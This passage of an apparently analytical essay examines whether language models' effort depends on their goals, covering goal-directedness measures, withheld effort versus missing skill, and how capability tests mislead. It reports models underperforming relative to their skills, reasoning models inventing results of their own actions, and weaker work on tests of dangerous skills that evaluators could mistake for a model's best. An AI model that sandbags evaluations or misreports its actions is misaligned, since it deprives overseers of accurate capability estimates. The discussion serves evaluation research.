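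Even clear evidence that stakes affect effort wouldn't support the shard theorists over their opponents, since the Othello program would respond to stakes too. The shard theorists would need to show that, with equally long reasoning, a model is more accurate when pursuing one goal than another. Carlon and colleagues compared accuracy at equal length only across prompts and effort settings.

### Withheld effort and missing competence

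A system that doesn't try hasn't lost the ability to succeed. To separate the two, a researcher needs an estimate of what the system could do if it tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, obtained one by breaking a task into parts and testing each part alone. They define a model's goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

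where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's score on the whole task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score it would get by using all its relevant skills. A value of 1 means full use of those skills, even if the model does the task imperfectly.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, and repeated measurements helped because each had a typical error of 10%. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the model could average 16.8 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then its actual gain over random choice, 1.2 cm, divided by its possible gain, 1.8 cm, or about 0.67.

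All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it moved on after measuring each block once. The longer context of the larger task didn't explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its measuring skill would have allowed.

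The shortfall was mainly in gathering information. When the task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which required only thought, several models made full use of their skills. These were early 2025 models without separate reasoning traces. The researchers tried some reasoning models, but those often invented the results of their own actions.

The method assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks, a weakness that Everitt and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the model also held back there, the estimate of its full ability would be too low and its goal-directedness would look too high. They also note that training may have given models competing aims, such as keeping answers short. A model that took only one measurement might have been competently pursuing that aim.

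Other work shows how easily the two are confused. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent pursuing a goal may fail consistently because it lacks the ability. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to separate having the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones. They measure the gap between a model's average score and an ideal score, which they set at 1 for mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 0.3% of a set of recent competition problems, so its gap was 0.997. The gap was this large mostly because the problems were too hard for a small model, and the measure, unlike Everitt and colleagues', doesn't account for ability.

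A model that withholds effort during training, by reasoning only briefly about some kind of task from the start, might never become competent at it. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong and earns the same reward, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem when it reasons at length and a 1% chance when it reasons briefly. In a group of eight answers, the chance of at least one right answer is 83% with long reasoning and 8% with short, so a model that reasoned briefly would rarely have a right answer to learn from.

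This version of the human argument seems most likely to apply to models, because it allows effort to shape lasting skill. But a habit of writing briefly would have the same effect, so the initial difference in effort needn't come from values.

### Whether models have the goals in question

Preferred outcomes don't improve a model's work. This could be because the model has a goal that doesn't affect its effort, or because its preference ranking doesn't describe a goal at all. Zhou and Ackerman favour the second explanation. They suggest that the usual ways of eliciting preferences don't find "desires" of the kind that motivate living creatures.

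If they are right, their experiment is weaker evidence about value-gated effort than it first appears, because offering a model something that isn't one of its goals can't show whether goals control its effort. The result does count against the narrower claim that a model works harder for whatever it ranks highly.

Rankings may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference could therefore influence what a model recommends or agrees to do without affecting how hard it works.

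A model's strongest goal might instead be to help whoever is asking. This would explain why urging a model to try harder works, and why Kumar and colleagues' models chose tasks that benefited the user over tasks that benefited themselves. Such a model would work hard on almost any ordinary request, because each would serve that goal, and so it would look fully retargetable to its users. Its effort would drop only when a request conflicted with the goal, as a harmful one might.

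This makes value-gated effort hard to distinguish from other explanations in everyday use. A general effort allocator, well-trained habits and a strong desire to help would all produce careful work on ordinary requests.

Habits can also limit retargeting when goals have no effect on how long the model reasons. Suppose a model has learned to reason at length about problems that look like competition mathematics and to answer chatty messages quickly. A charity and a bank both ask it to check a loan calculation. Both get a long, careful answer if they send the bare equation. But if the charity puts the same calculation in a friendly message, it may get a short, careless answer, and someone comparing the two clients might wrongly conclude that the model cares more about banks.

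The Stockfish example shows a deeper version of the same limit. A new goal may require tasks the system has never practised, and more effort won't fully make up for the missing skill. Whether this matters depends on how much the tasks change. Two goals that both require solving equations, for example, can rely on the same skill.

### What a capability test measures

Whichever account is right, a score records what a model did under one framing, and its performance under another may be better or worse.

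A test can overstate what a model will do in practice. In Everitt and colleagues' study, models measured blocks more carefully when measuring was the whole task, so a test of that skill alone would have predicted better towers than the models built. Tests can also overstate performance when several problems share a budget, and general ability poorly predicts by how much. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on a combined index of more than fifty benchmarks with how far each model fell short of the best division of the budget in hindsight. The shortfalls differed by an average of 9.6 to 21.0 percentage points between models within 3 points of each other on the index, and by 12.0 to 19.2 between models more than 4 points apart.

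GPT-5.5, the model with the highest index score, fell 43.75% short in mathematics without tools under the tightest budget, while a mid-ranked model fell only 4.32% short. The comparison covers few models, and GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode, so its index score may not describe it well in that setting. Still, a buyer who picked a model by its benchmark scores could easily choose one that wastes a shared budget.

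A test can also understate what a model can do, which matters most when testing for dangerous skills. If the prompt states a harmful purpose, the model may produce weaker work than it would for the same task with an innocent purpose. An evaluator would notice a refusal but could mistake weak work for the model's best.

To measure a model's competence, a developer should test the same task under several framings and effort settings, and treat the best result as a lower limit on what the model can do. To predict its ordinary performance, the developer should use a framing that matches how people will use the model, including any other tasks that will share its token budget.

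If a developer tries several framings and picks the one with the best score, that score is partly luck, as with the hindsight division. The developer should therefore use one set of questions to choose the framing and a fresh set to measure the model's accuracy under it.
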